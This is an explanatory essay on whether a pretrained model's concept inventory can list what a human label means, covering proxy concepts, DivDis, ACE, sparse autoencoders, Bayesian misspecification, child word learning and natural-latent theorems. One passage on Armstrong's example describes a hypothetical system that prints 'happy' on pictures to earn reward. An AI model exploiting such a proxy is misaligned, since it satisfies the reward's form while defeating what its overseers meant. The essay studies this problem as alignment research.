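# Natural abstractions and whether a pretrained model's concepts are enough to list what humans mean

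## Using a pretrained model to list what a label could mean

A machine-learning system can learn a concept from labelled examples. For instance, a person labels some photographs "tank" and others "no tank", and a training program adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. A concept here is a way of sorting cases by whether, or how far, each one belongs. Any finite set of labels fits many concepts, but the labeller usually had one in mind, the intended concept. One proposal for finding it is to take a large model already trained for other purposes, list the concepts in it that fit the labels, and then ask the labeller a few well-chosen questions. The list helps only if it includes the intended concept. The usual reason to expect that it will is the conjecture that there are natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that a wide range of capable learners would come to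 use. If most human concepts are natural abstractions, a capable model should have them too.

### Labels that several concepts fit

The standard illustration is an apocryphal story about camouflaged tanks, which Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* from a 1998 account by Neil Fraser. In the story, the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone in the 1980s. It trained a neural network on half of them, and the network sorted the other half correctly. But its answers on a new set of photographs were random. Eventually someone noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on a cloudy day and all the pictures without tanks on a sunny one, so the network had sorted them by the colour of the sky.

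Leask and colleagues then recreated the story in an experiment, with the weather reversed. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and trained an existing image model, CLIP, to tell them apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but it no longer separated them cleanly on new pictures, where light and tanks were less closely correlated. Brightness had served as a proxy concept, which is one that agrees with the intended concept on the cases seen but differs from it on others.

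Real data sets have the same flaw. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place as treatment. A classifier meant to find patients who haven't been treated yet can score well on this data by detecting drains, and then do badly on those patients.

Lee and colleagues give the problem a precise form. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions a learner could end up with, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected error of function $f$ on cases drawn from the source $p$ that supplied the labels. The functions that do nearly perfectly are

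$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

If every tank picture is bright and every empty forest picture is dark, the tank detector and the brightness detector both belong to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Removing either one requires information from outside the source, because even ten times as many labels from the same source would fit both.

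### What a pretrained model has inside

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large, general body of data before it is applied to a particular job. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Leask and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, meaning they continued its training on their small set of tank pictures.

Such a network turns each input into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an internal representation. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each sentence or picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training arranges these points so that inputs that resemble each other in ways useful for prediction tend to end up in related places.

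Researchers find concepts in this space in several ways. A concept may correspond to a direction, so that the further a sentence lies along it, the more strongly the concept applies. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, mention a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that the AI company Anthropic found in one of its models. Anthropic manipulated this direction to produce a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. Individual units of a network rarely line up with such directions, so researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

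A concept may also correspond to a cluster of points. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) finds clusters in a language model's representations. It then has another language model name each cluster in two to six English words, based on the word fragments and sentences in it. The paper sensibly treats these names as hypotheses, since the cases a cluster covers may differ from those its name suggests.

One can also work from descriptions in words. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) asks a language model for the concepts most relevant to a task and removes those that are too long, too similar to one another or absent from the data. It then uses CLIP, which places text and images in a shared space, to measure how well each remaining concept fits each image.

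A model's concept inventory, the set of concepts that such methods can read out of it, depends on the reading method as well as on the model. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders did not beat classifiers built directly on the model's representations. Peng and colleagues give as a reason that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction carries less information than the representation it started from. A model can therefore hold information about a concept that its inventory lacks. They defend the dictionaries by noting that those tasks began with a concept somebody had already named, whereas a list is useful when nobody can yet name what the labels track.

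### Hypothesis enumeration, step by step

Hypothesis enumeration means listing the concepts in an inventory that fit the labelled examples, as candidates for the intended concept. The full procedure, which adds a stage of questioning, is as follows.

1. Generate candidates from the inventory. For the tank pictures these might include "contains a tank", "bright light", "long shadows" and "seen from ground level".
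2. Drop the candidates that the labels contradict. If one tank picture looks down from a hilltop, "seen from ground level" goes. People mislabel things, so a practical version tolerates a few errors.
3. Rank the rest, by how well each predicts the labels or by how plausible it is as a reading of the word "tank".
4. Search a pool of unlabelled cases for those on which the leading candidates disagree, such as a tank at dusk or an empty clearing at noon.
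5. Ask a person about those cases, drop the candidates that the answers contradict, and repeat.

The questioning is cheap if one chooses the questions well. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, work out how to choose. Their program samples candidate solutions to a vaguely worded task from a language model, drops those that break the stated requirements, and scores possible questions by the information it can expect from the answers. Suppose a set $\mathcal{H}$ of equally likely candidates remains, and let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be those compatible with answer $a$. The uncertainty left after the question is, on average,

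$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{a} |\mathcal{H}_a| \log |\mathcal{H}_a| .$$

A yes-or-no question leaves the least uncertainty on average when its two answers split the candidates in half. With 16 candidates, the uncertainty starts at 4 bits. An even split leaves 3 bits, whereas asking whether one particular candidate is correct leaves about 3.66 on average. Ten even splits would cut a thousand candidates down to one. A long list therefore adds little work for the labeller, as long as there are questions that split it evenly.

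Using a language model to rank possible meanings is riskier than using it to list them, because its estimates of what people probably mean reflect the average person in its training data. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that it may misinterpret a user who departs from that average, so they count all surviving candidates as equally likely. This removes the bias from the choice of question, but the candidates are still biased because the program samples them from the model, and a meaning that the model almost never produces will seldom be listed.

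### Concept extrapolation, and Diversify and Disambiguate

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, came to the same procedure from a worry about the goals of AI systems. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the concept past that breakdown. In his example, a system earns reward for pictures of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" printed on them. Once the system can alter the text, a picture can have one without the other, and the system needs candidate interpretations of what the reward was for.

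Armstrong considers pictures in which one handwritten digit sits above another, both zeros or both ones. People see two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of candidates. Unlabelled pictures reduce that number because they determine which differences between candidates matter. If they show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the candidates worth separating. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, other features matter.

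*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. A standard agent reached it in 59.13% of levels, little better than the 55.50% achieved by always going right. The researchers' own agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward, and their algorithm, ACE, produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person can tell which is right by looking at one typical picture for each. With that one bit of information and some further training, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a modest gain in one game with two candidates, reported by the company that owns the algorithm, but it shows that the full process can work, from generating hypotheses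 to having a person choose one and retraining the agent.

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, or DivDis, had carried out the same steps on images and text a year earlier. Lee and colleagues train one network with several output heads, each representing a candidate meaning of the label. Every head must fit the labelled examples. On unlabelled cases from the new setting, training also reduces the mutual information between heads, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could invert all of another's answers and still rely on the same feature. If the labelled examples show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head can learn to sort by animal and another by background. The method then picks the unlabelled cases on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and obtains labels for them.

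The most telling result comes from Lee and colleagues' test on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, while the test set mixed them. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, a pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and adding the questioning stage raised that only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. The questions helped little unless the list already included a good candidate.

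Later work suggests that the generating step is harder than this. In *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the way DivDis trains its heads to make statistically independent predictions, which is appropriate only if the concepts are uncorrelated in the new setting. ACE assumes only that the concepts disagree at some minimum rate, and trains the heads to differ more confidently on the cases where they already differ most. On a milder version of the bird task, its heads matched the type of bird in 92.8% of cases and the background in 90.7%, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis.

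ACE also pushes each candidate's boundary into sparsely populated regions of the representation space. Daniels and colleagues justify this by assuming that human concepts have their boundaries there too, which they support by appealing to the natural abstractions hypothesis. They concede that heads may still learn to disagree over features unrelated to anything the labeller meant.

### Taking the candidates from the model

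DivDis and ACE train one candidate per head, mostly with two heads. A pretrained model already has far more concepts that could serve as candidates. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use such concepts to find out, for example, what makes people click on a headline. They train a sparse autoencoder on a pretrained model's representations of the headlines and keep the dictionary entries that best predict clicks. A language model then describes each entry by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all. One resulting hypothesis is "mentions being surprised or shocked".

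In tests where the researchers knew the right answers in advance, the method beat its rivals by at least 0.06 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Movva and colleagues report that on real data it yielded about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods that rely on language models alone, while using a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. The inventories are a strange mixture. Peng and colleagues print some entries learned from speeches in the US Congress, including "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", which a researcher might have thought of without help, and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

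That method only produces a list of predictors, and the people who clicked on headlines had no intended concept in mind. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) involves a user and starts from a phrase such as "healthy food". A pretrained model proposes narrower concepts to include or exclude, then retrieves borderline pictures, such as a salad under a heavy cream dressing, and the user decides whether each one fits. In a small sample of 18 sessions, each an hour and a half long, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1 than ones for which a language model broke the concept down without the user. Wang and colleagues also observed that people often began with only a vague idea and worked out what they meant by looking at the borderline cases, so their intended concept was still partly unsettled when the model drew up the list.

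### Dog, weed, cruel

Wang and colleagues give dogs, cars and tomatoes as examples of things whose identity people agree on. Suppose someone labels photographs "dog" or "not dog", and every dog happens to be a pet indoors. "Animal with a collar" and "furry animal on a carpet" may both fit the labels. A photograph of a stray on a beach, labeled "dog", would count against both. A model trained on millions of pictures plausibly has something close to the intended concept.

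"Weed" is a harder case. A gardener labels dandelions and thistles as weeds, but not roses or lettuces. The label could mean "wild species", "plant outside the rows", "plant on an official list of weeds" or "plant that this gardener doesn't want here", among other things. A potato that comes up among the beans fits some of these meanings but not others. The same potato plant would be a crop two metres away or in a neighbour's plot, so botany alone cannot determine which plants are weeds.

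If people label a set of stories as cruel or not cruel, their labels might fit "causes suffering", "causes suffering on purpose" or "causes suffering without a good enough reason". A painful operation that saves a patient isn't cruel, which rules out the first meaning. But two careful labellers may disagree about a borderline case, such as a given farming practice, because they may disagree about what counts as a good enough reason.

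For each of these words, the procedure needs coverage, meaning that the inventory must contain the intended concept or one close enough for the purpose. If it contains neither, asking more questions cannot fix the problem. The failure is detectable if the answers contradict every candidate. But the procedure looks for cases on which its candidates disagree, not cases where they all make the same mistake, so a proxy concept can survive every round. Whether the inventory contains the intended concept depends on facts about dogs, weeds and cruelty, and about the people and models that learn about them.

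## The argument that the list can be trusted only if human concepts are convergent

The case for tying hypothesis enumeration to natural abstractions runs as follows.

1. Enumeration finds the intended concept only if the inventory has coverage.
2. A model's inventory holds the concepts that were useful to the model in training.
3. The fact that a model is capable therefore assures coverage only of concepts that every capable learner comes to use.
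4. So anyone who trusts the list because the model is capable needs the intended concept to be one on which capable learners converge.

Convergence here means that independently trained learners end up with the same concepts. If "dog" is convergent and "weed" isn't, a model's general capability is a reason to expect "dog" on its list but not, by itself, "weed". Each premise of the argument needs some qualification, which narrows the conclusion.

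### Near misses and combinations

The list can cover a human concept without matching it exactly, and how close the match must be depends on how serious an error would be. A program that sorts holiday photographs is still useful if it misjudges one dog in a hundred, but a classifier that misreads one chest X-ray in a hundred may be useless if the misread ones belong to the untreated patients it is supposed to find.

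Agreement on 99% of cases is also an average over one source of cases, and agreement can be much lower on another. And a system that searches for cases that score highly on the proxy, like Armstrong's imagined system that can print "happy" on a picture, will tend to find cases where the proxy and the intended concept differ.

An inventory can also reach concepts it doesn't list by combining those it does. It might lack "weed" but have "plant" and "unwanted". Searching these combinations takes few extra questions. Narrowing 32,768 concepts to one takes 15 questions if each halves the list. Under the same condition, the 536,854,528 pairs take 29 questions, and the nearly six trillion triples take about 43.

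However, combining concepts has limits. Twenty yes-or-no concepts can divide the world into up to 1,048,576 kinds of case. If every way of assigning yes and no to those kinds counts as a candidate, the program can't learn anything about one kind from a label for another. And no combination can separate two cases that every listed concept treats alike. If no listed concept depends on what the gardener planted where, every combination gives the same answer for a potato among the beans as for one in the potato bed.

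### What a model's capability assures

A network mostly learns concepts that help with its training task. It may also learn one distinction as a by-product of another, or lack the capacity for one that would help only rarely. Which concepts help depends on the task. A model that learns to match photographs with captions gains nothing from separating weeds from crops if both are captioned only as "plants".

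A model's capability guarantees that "weed" is on the list only if all capable learners converge on that concept. If some capable learners lack it, the model could be one of them. If most have it, the concept is probably on the list. For example, if 95% of capable learners have the concept and the model is typical, the probability is 0.95. But an instruction usually involves many concepts. With 20 of them, each present independently with that probability, the chance of having them all is only 0.36.

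A model may have a concept that isn't convergent, either by luck or because it learned from people who have the concept, as when a language model trains on thousands of gardeners' complaints about weeds. In the second case, the reason to trust the list is the content of the training data rather than the model's capability, and that reason needs its own defence. One can also check directly by comparing a candidate's answers with a person's on new cases. So convergence is necessary only if trust in the list rests on capability alone.

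### Contained, readable, guaranteed

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model contains a concept, that people can read the concept out, and that the concept is guaranteed to be there. A model contains the concept of a collapsed lung if its representations of X-rays hold enough information, in usable form, to tell collapsed lungs from healthy ones. People can read the concept out if they have a method, such as a sparse autoencoder, that turns this information into a candidate on the list. A guarantee requires an argument that any learner of a certain kind must have the concept.

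In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) say they believe that concepts do converge to a large extent in practice. Their evidence is that language works at all, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can interpret, and that different networks seem to share representations. But they also note the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and have radically different internal structures. Equal skill at prediction therefore doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Their theorems state the extra conditions under which one learner's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

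Even such a guarantee wouldn't ensure that the list is complete. It establishes that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell note that the two parties would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which variables. A convergent concept could therefore be in the model but missing from the list. The argument for the list also needs the premise that available methods can read out the concepts capable models share, which convergence doesn't imply.

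### How many labels it takes to expose a proxy

Labels are very good at removing candidates unrelated to the intended concept. Suppose an inventory has 32,768 unrelated candidates, and each matches any given label half the time. On average, 32 of them match all of the first ten labels, and 0.03 match all of the first twenty. A candidate that matches twenty labels is therefore very unlikely to do so by chance.

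It may still be a proxy. If a proxy disagrees with the intended concept on a fraction $d$ of cases, and the labelled cases come at random from the same source, it survives $n$ labels with probability

$$(1-d)^n .$$

A proxy that agrees with the intended concept on 99% of cases matches all twenty labels with probability 0.82. For a 95% chance that at least one label contradicts the proxy, you need 299 labels, or about 3,000 if the proxy agrees on 99.9% of cases. If the proxy and the intended concept never differ in the data, then $d = 0$ and no number of labels can rule the proxy out.

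Well-chosen cases can separate a proxy from the intended concept much faster, provided that another candidate disagrees with the proxy on those cases. In the tank experiment by Leask and colleagues, the algorithm flagged both brightness and a second hypothesis about what the labels meant. They report that looking at the two most extreme pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed was enough to tell the hypotheses apart. The classifier for the second hypothesis then sorted the new pictures correctly. This was a company's demonstration, published without technical details.

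### Updating on a list that lacks the right answer

Bayesian updating is the standard way to allow for labelling errors, because it weighs candidates instead of eliminating them at the first contradiction. Each candidate starts with a prior probability. For each label, the program multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability of that label if the candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled values are the posterior probabilities.

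Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can hide a gap in the list, because any probability that one candidate loses goes to the others, even if all of them are wrong. Statisticians call a list with no correct candidate misspecified. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior for such a list concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth does.

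For labels this has a simple meaning. Let each candidate allow for a labelling error with probability $\eta$, and suppose that in fact the labeller always follows the intended concept. A candidate that disagrees with the intended concept on a fraction $d$ of cases then has divergence

$$(1-d)\log\frac{1}{1-\eta} + d\log\frac{1}{\eta},$$

which grows with $d$ whenever $\eta$ is below one half. So the nearest candidate is the one that disagrees least often. Take $\eta = 0.05$ and two proxies, one wrong on 1% of cases and the other on 5%. After 100 labels the better proxy will typically have four fewer contradictions, and each contradiction counts 19 to 1. If the two started level, the odds in its favour are now $19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1. The program would report near-certainty in a concept that nobody had in mind.

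The program may never settle on one proxy. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, but that this set may have more than one member and the posterior may never converge within it. For example, if two proxies are each wrong on a different 1% of cases, the difference between the number of labels that contradict each one goes up and down at random. The program can then keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other for as long as it receives labels.

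Adding "none of these" to the list can still leave large differences between the listed concepts and the intended one unnoticed. To compete with the other candidates, this option must give some probability to each label. If it stands for every other possible way of sorting the cases, weighted equally, it gives each new label a probability of one half. Suppose a proxy that is right on 99% of cases matches twenty labels in a row, as it will 82% of the time. With the same error allowance of 5%, the evidence then favours the proxy over "none of these" by about 376,000 to 1. In the long run, the option comes out ahead only if every listed concept disagrees with the intended one on more than about 22% of cases. Cutting the error allowance to 1% lowers that threshold to about 15%.

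A person who reads the candidates' descriptions may do better. Someone who sees only "bright light" and "long shadows" on the list will notice that tanks are missing. But a close proxy may have a description that sounds right, and users who discover what they mean by looking at borderline cases can't object to the description until they see those cases. Mixing some random cases in with the disputed ones is a sensible precaution, although it can take hundreds of random cases to catch a close proxy.

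### What a child must have before hearing a word

The best argument that human concepts are convergent enough for the list is that children often learn a word from only a few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a study by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in which an adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked a child for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children inferred from one or two such exchanges that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half remembered the pairing five weeks later.

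Wentworth and Lorell, in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, ask what a child would need if the word could mean anything at all. Suppose that what the child sees amounts to a million bits of information, and that any yes-or-no rule applied to those bits is a possible meaning. There are

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

such rules. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so picking out one rule would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labels, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of atoms in the known universe has about 80. Since children manage with a handful of examples, nearly all the work of narrowing down the possible meanings must happen before they hear the word.

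On this account, a child first forms concepts by looking at the world, as a clustering program groups similar data points, and then learns which word goes with which concept. If the clusters barely overlap, about one example per word is enough. Wentworth and Lorell add that two people must attach the same word to roughly matching concepts to understand each other. A theory of word meaning therefore needs a set of concepts that is rich enough for everyday language, small enough to learn from, and equivalent across minds. Natural abstractions would meet all three requirements.

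Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, reach a similar view of the starting point through a different argument. If a learner gives equal prior probability to every set of objects in the world, the learner's best guess about a new word is always that it applies only to the examples already seen. Any learner who generalises must therefore give zero or near-zero prior probability to most of the logically possible meanings.

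### How people choose among meanings

A short list doesn't settle the matter, because its members overlap. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Three more Dalmatians fit exactly the same meanings, and yet "Dalmatian" now seems likelier. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this by the size of each meaning's extension, the set of cases to which a concept applies. If a speaker picks $n$ examples $X$ at random from the extension of the concept $h$, the probability of getting those examples is

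$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

when they all belong to it, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours smaller extensions, and more strongly with each new example. Suppose there were ten dogs for every Dalmatian, and a learner began by thinking "dog" twenty times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian, "dog" would still lead by 2 to 1. After four, "Dalmatian" would lead by 500 to 1, because four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant any dog.

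The learner can consider several meanings at once. In the model, the probability that "fep" applies to a new object is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that include both the object and the examples. After one example, several meanings are still plausible, so the learner becomes gradually less confident as objects become less similar to the example. After three, one meaning usually has most of the probability, and the learner behaves almost as if following a rule.

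Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 university students and two groups of 36 children aged three and four. Participants helped Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, find objects that matched his words. The students chose from 24 photographs. In the better controlled of the two experiments with children, the experimenter held up ten toys and asked whether each one was a "fep". The table shows the share of matching objects to which participants applied the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

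| Examples of the word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian, or the like | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The experimenter showed the children terriers instead of Dalmatians, and named the single example three times so that they heard the word as often as with three examples. The children still generalised more narrowly from three similar objects than from one object named three times. They were evidently counting examples, which fits the size principle better than a theory that children merely associate sounds with sights. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 once Xu and Tenenbaum added a preference for everyday categories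 such as "dog", with its strength fitted to the data. The model did not need that preference to fit the children's choices.

These results are striking for so simple a model, but they bear more on how people choose from a list than on why the right meaning is on it. Xu and Tenenbaum built the list from the same students' judgements. The students rated how similar pairs of the objects were, a clustering program arranged the objects in a tree, and nearly every cluster became a candidate meaning. The tree still included some odd candidates, such as one for dogs with large patches of white. The model gave more prior probability to clusters that stand out from their surroundings, so "dog" started with a weight of 0.131 and the whitish dogs with 0.023. The list was bound to include the right meaning, because the list and the answers came from the same people.

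The size principle also applies only partly to hypothesis enumeration. In another study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, children chose the second and third examples themselves, hoping to win a sticker by finding two more feps. They picked similar objects and learned that they were right, but then applied the word more broadly than children whose teacher had chosen the same kind of examples. This was rational, because examples that the learner picks are not a random sample of what the word covers. A program that chooses which cases to ask about is in the same position, so it shouldn't treat the narrowness of its own questions as evidence for a narrow concept. If it applied the size principle to a biased collection of tank pictures, it would favour "tank in bright light" over "tank".

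### A shared brain and a helpful speaker

Few-shot word learning shows that a child and an adult favour similar meanings, but not that every capable learner would. One commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* pointed out that the set of possible meanings could be immense, provided that children and adults have similar priors over it. If Bob tells Alice to meet him at "the moon", she knows which one he means because they both come from Earth, although the galaxy has countless others. Wentworth largely accepted this and suggested that the claim should be about the number of meanings with significant prior probability. This concession matters because similar priors might come from the way human brains work as easily as from the structure of the world.

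Steven Byrnes argued for this alternative in the comments on the same essay. He agreed that children form concepts before they learn the words for them, but he thought people's concepts match because people have almost the same learning algorithm and live in similar environments. He argued that some human concepts may be describable only as whatever that algorithm produces. For example, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, "salient" implies someone with selective attention, and "too much" implies background norms. Words such as "jagged" and "dappled" depend on how the human visual system analyses a scene.

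Wentworth recalled that edges and dappled textures were among the first things researchers found inside artificial vision networks, so he thought they might be specific to vision but not to the human brain. He granted the point for words loaded with human values. Another kind of mind might still form such concepts to predict people, but it would probably have to model much of the human learning algorithm. The word-learning argument is therefore fairly strong for words like "dog" but weak for words like "cruel".

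Speakers also help children learn what words mean. As Xu and Tenenbaum recount, children of 18 months who hear "Look, a fep!" while looking at something else will follow the speaker's gaze to find what the word refers to. In another study, an adult announced that she would "glip" a doll, did one thing and exclaimed "Oops!", then did another and exclaimed "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) built a model that infers what speakers are trying to talk about while it learns their vocabulary, and it predicts that a learner can sometimes pick up a word from a single trial. A gaze or an exclamation carries information that the count of one bit per label leaves out, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how strong the prior restrictions on meaning are. They must still be strong, because this extra information can't come close to closing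 a gap of 301,030 digits.

Psychologists also dispute how children learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* treats learning a word as comparing hypotheses the child already has, whereas *Word learning as category formation* offers an alternative to this global comparison. If children build part of a meaning while they learn the word, they start with a way of building concepts and needn't already have the finished one. In *What does it take to learn a word?*, Samuelson and McMurray report that recent work explains vocabulary learning by general-purpose processes instead of constraints specific to language. This is mildly encouraging for natural abstractions, since a machine is more likely to share a general-purpose process than a specialised human one, although a process that people use for many tasks could still be unique to humans.

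At best, the argument covers only concepts that people pass on to one another. A commenter on the essay observed that people have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate more concepts than they have settled words for. For example, a gardener's private sense of which plants don't belong may never have to match anyone else's. Another commenter suggested that people think in terms of a shared, objective world partly because this makes communication possible. If so, a learner that never had to talk to anyone might divide the world up differently. Observing children learn from adults can't settle this, because both have human brains and both need to communicate. A better test is to compare learners that differ in how they work and in what they learned from, which artificial neural networks make possible.

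## What natural abstractions are and what has been proved about them

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, splits it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far from the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that learners of many different designs come to use approximately the same summaries.

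A sled on a snowy hill contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict its speed at the bottom you need little more than the height of the hill and the friction of the snow. You can ignore the jiggling of each atom because its effects soon disappear into noise. If most systems are like this, a learner with limited memory does best to keep the few quantities that matter and drop the rest. A second learner in the same world has reason to keep the same quantities.

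Which quantities matter depends on the distance. The thistles in a garden matter next door, because their seeds blow over the fence, but nothing about the garden matters on another planet. A summary is therefore natural for predictions over some range of distances and times, which the three claims don't specify.

Coverage requires that the intended concept be a natural summary and that the model have learned that summary. Convergence supplies the second condition. Human-compatibility, as worded above, doesn't quite supply the first, because it is the claim that natural summaries are human concepts, and coverage needs the converse, that human concepts are natural summaries. Every natural abstraction could be a familiar human concept even if "weed" weren't a natural abstraction. Abstractability alone doesn't help either, since it's possible that neither people nor the model use the summaries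 that exist. In slides for a talk, Wentworth states the hypothesis in the direction coverage needs, but only for "most human concepts", which doesn't settle whether any particular concept is a natural summary.

### Grue, natural kinds and natural properties

Philosophers were asking a similar question long before machine learning. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The two words fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies this. The more complicated definition of "grue" doesn't justify it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

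W. V. O. Quine answered in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that people are born with a sense of similarity. Green things strike them as alike and grue things don't, and natural selection explains why this sense tends to give good predictions. On this view, people could agree on their concepts because they have similar brains, as Byrnes also suggested about children learning words. A machine with a different sense of similarity might not share their concepts.

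David Lewis argued in 1983 that the difference lies in the world. Some properties, such as mass and charge, mark real resemblances between things, and other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply one can define them from these. Lewis also held that when people's use of a word fits several properties, the word tends to refer to the most natural one. If so, ranking candidates by naturalness would often pick out the intended concept. Wentworth is closer to Lewis than to Quine because he looks for the source of agreement in the world. But he defines naturalness by what is useful for prediction, so one can test his hypothesis by examining what learners learn.

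### Two agents who make the same predictions

To state a theorem, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Both models cover two observable parts of it, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two regions of space or two moments in time. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with completely different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers instead of observing.

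Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could in principle work out hers. The answer depends on two properties.

A variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent once you know its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

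Suppose someone rolls a loaded die many times. The early rolls help you predict the later ones only because they help you work out how the die is loaded. Once you know the loading, the early rolls don't improve your predictions, so the loading mediates between early and late rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables mediate in this way, since people usually introduce latent variables to explain why parts of the world depend on each other.

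A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it, so that

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example, to the extent that any small patch of the bicycle reveals it.

A natural latent is a variable that explains all the dependence between two parts of a system (mediation) and that you can recover from either part alone (redundancy).

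### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The first theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Intuitively, the mediator must contain all the information that the two parts share, and a redundant variable consists entirely of shared information.

The proof for two parts is short. Given a value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

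The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ as the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, in bits, that remains after observing one part. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which $\Lambda$ makes the parts exactly independent. For two parts, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once you know $\Lambda$ is then at most

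$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

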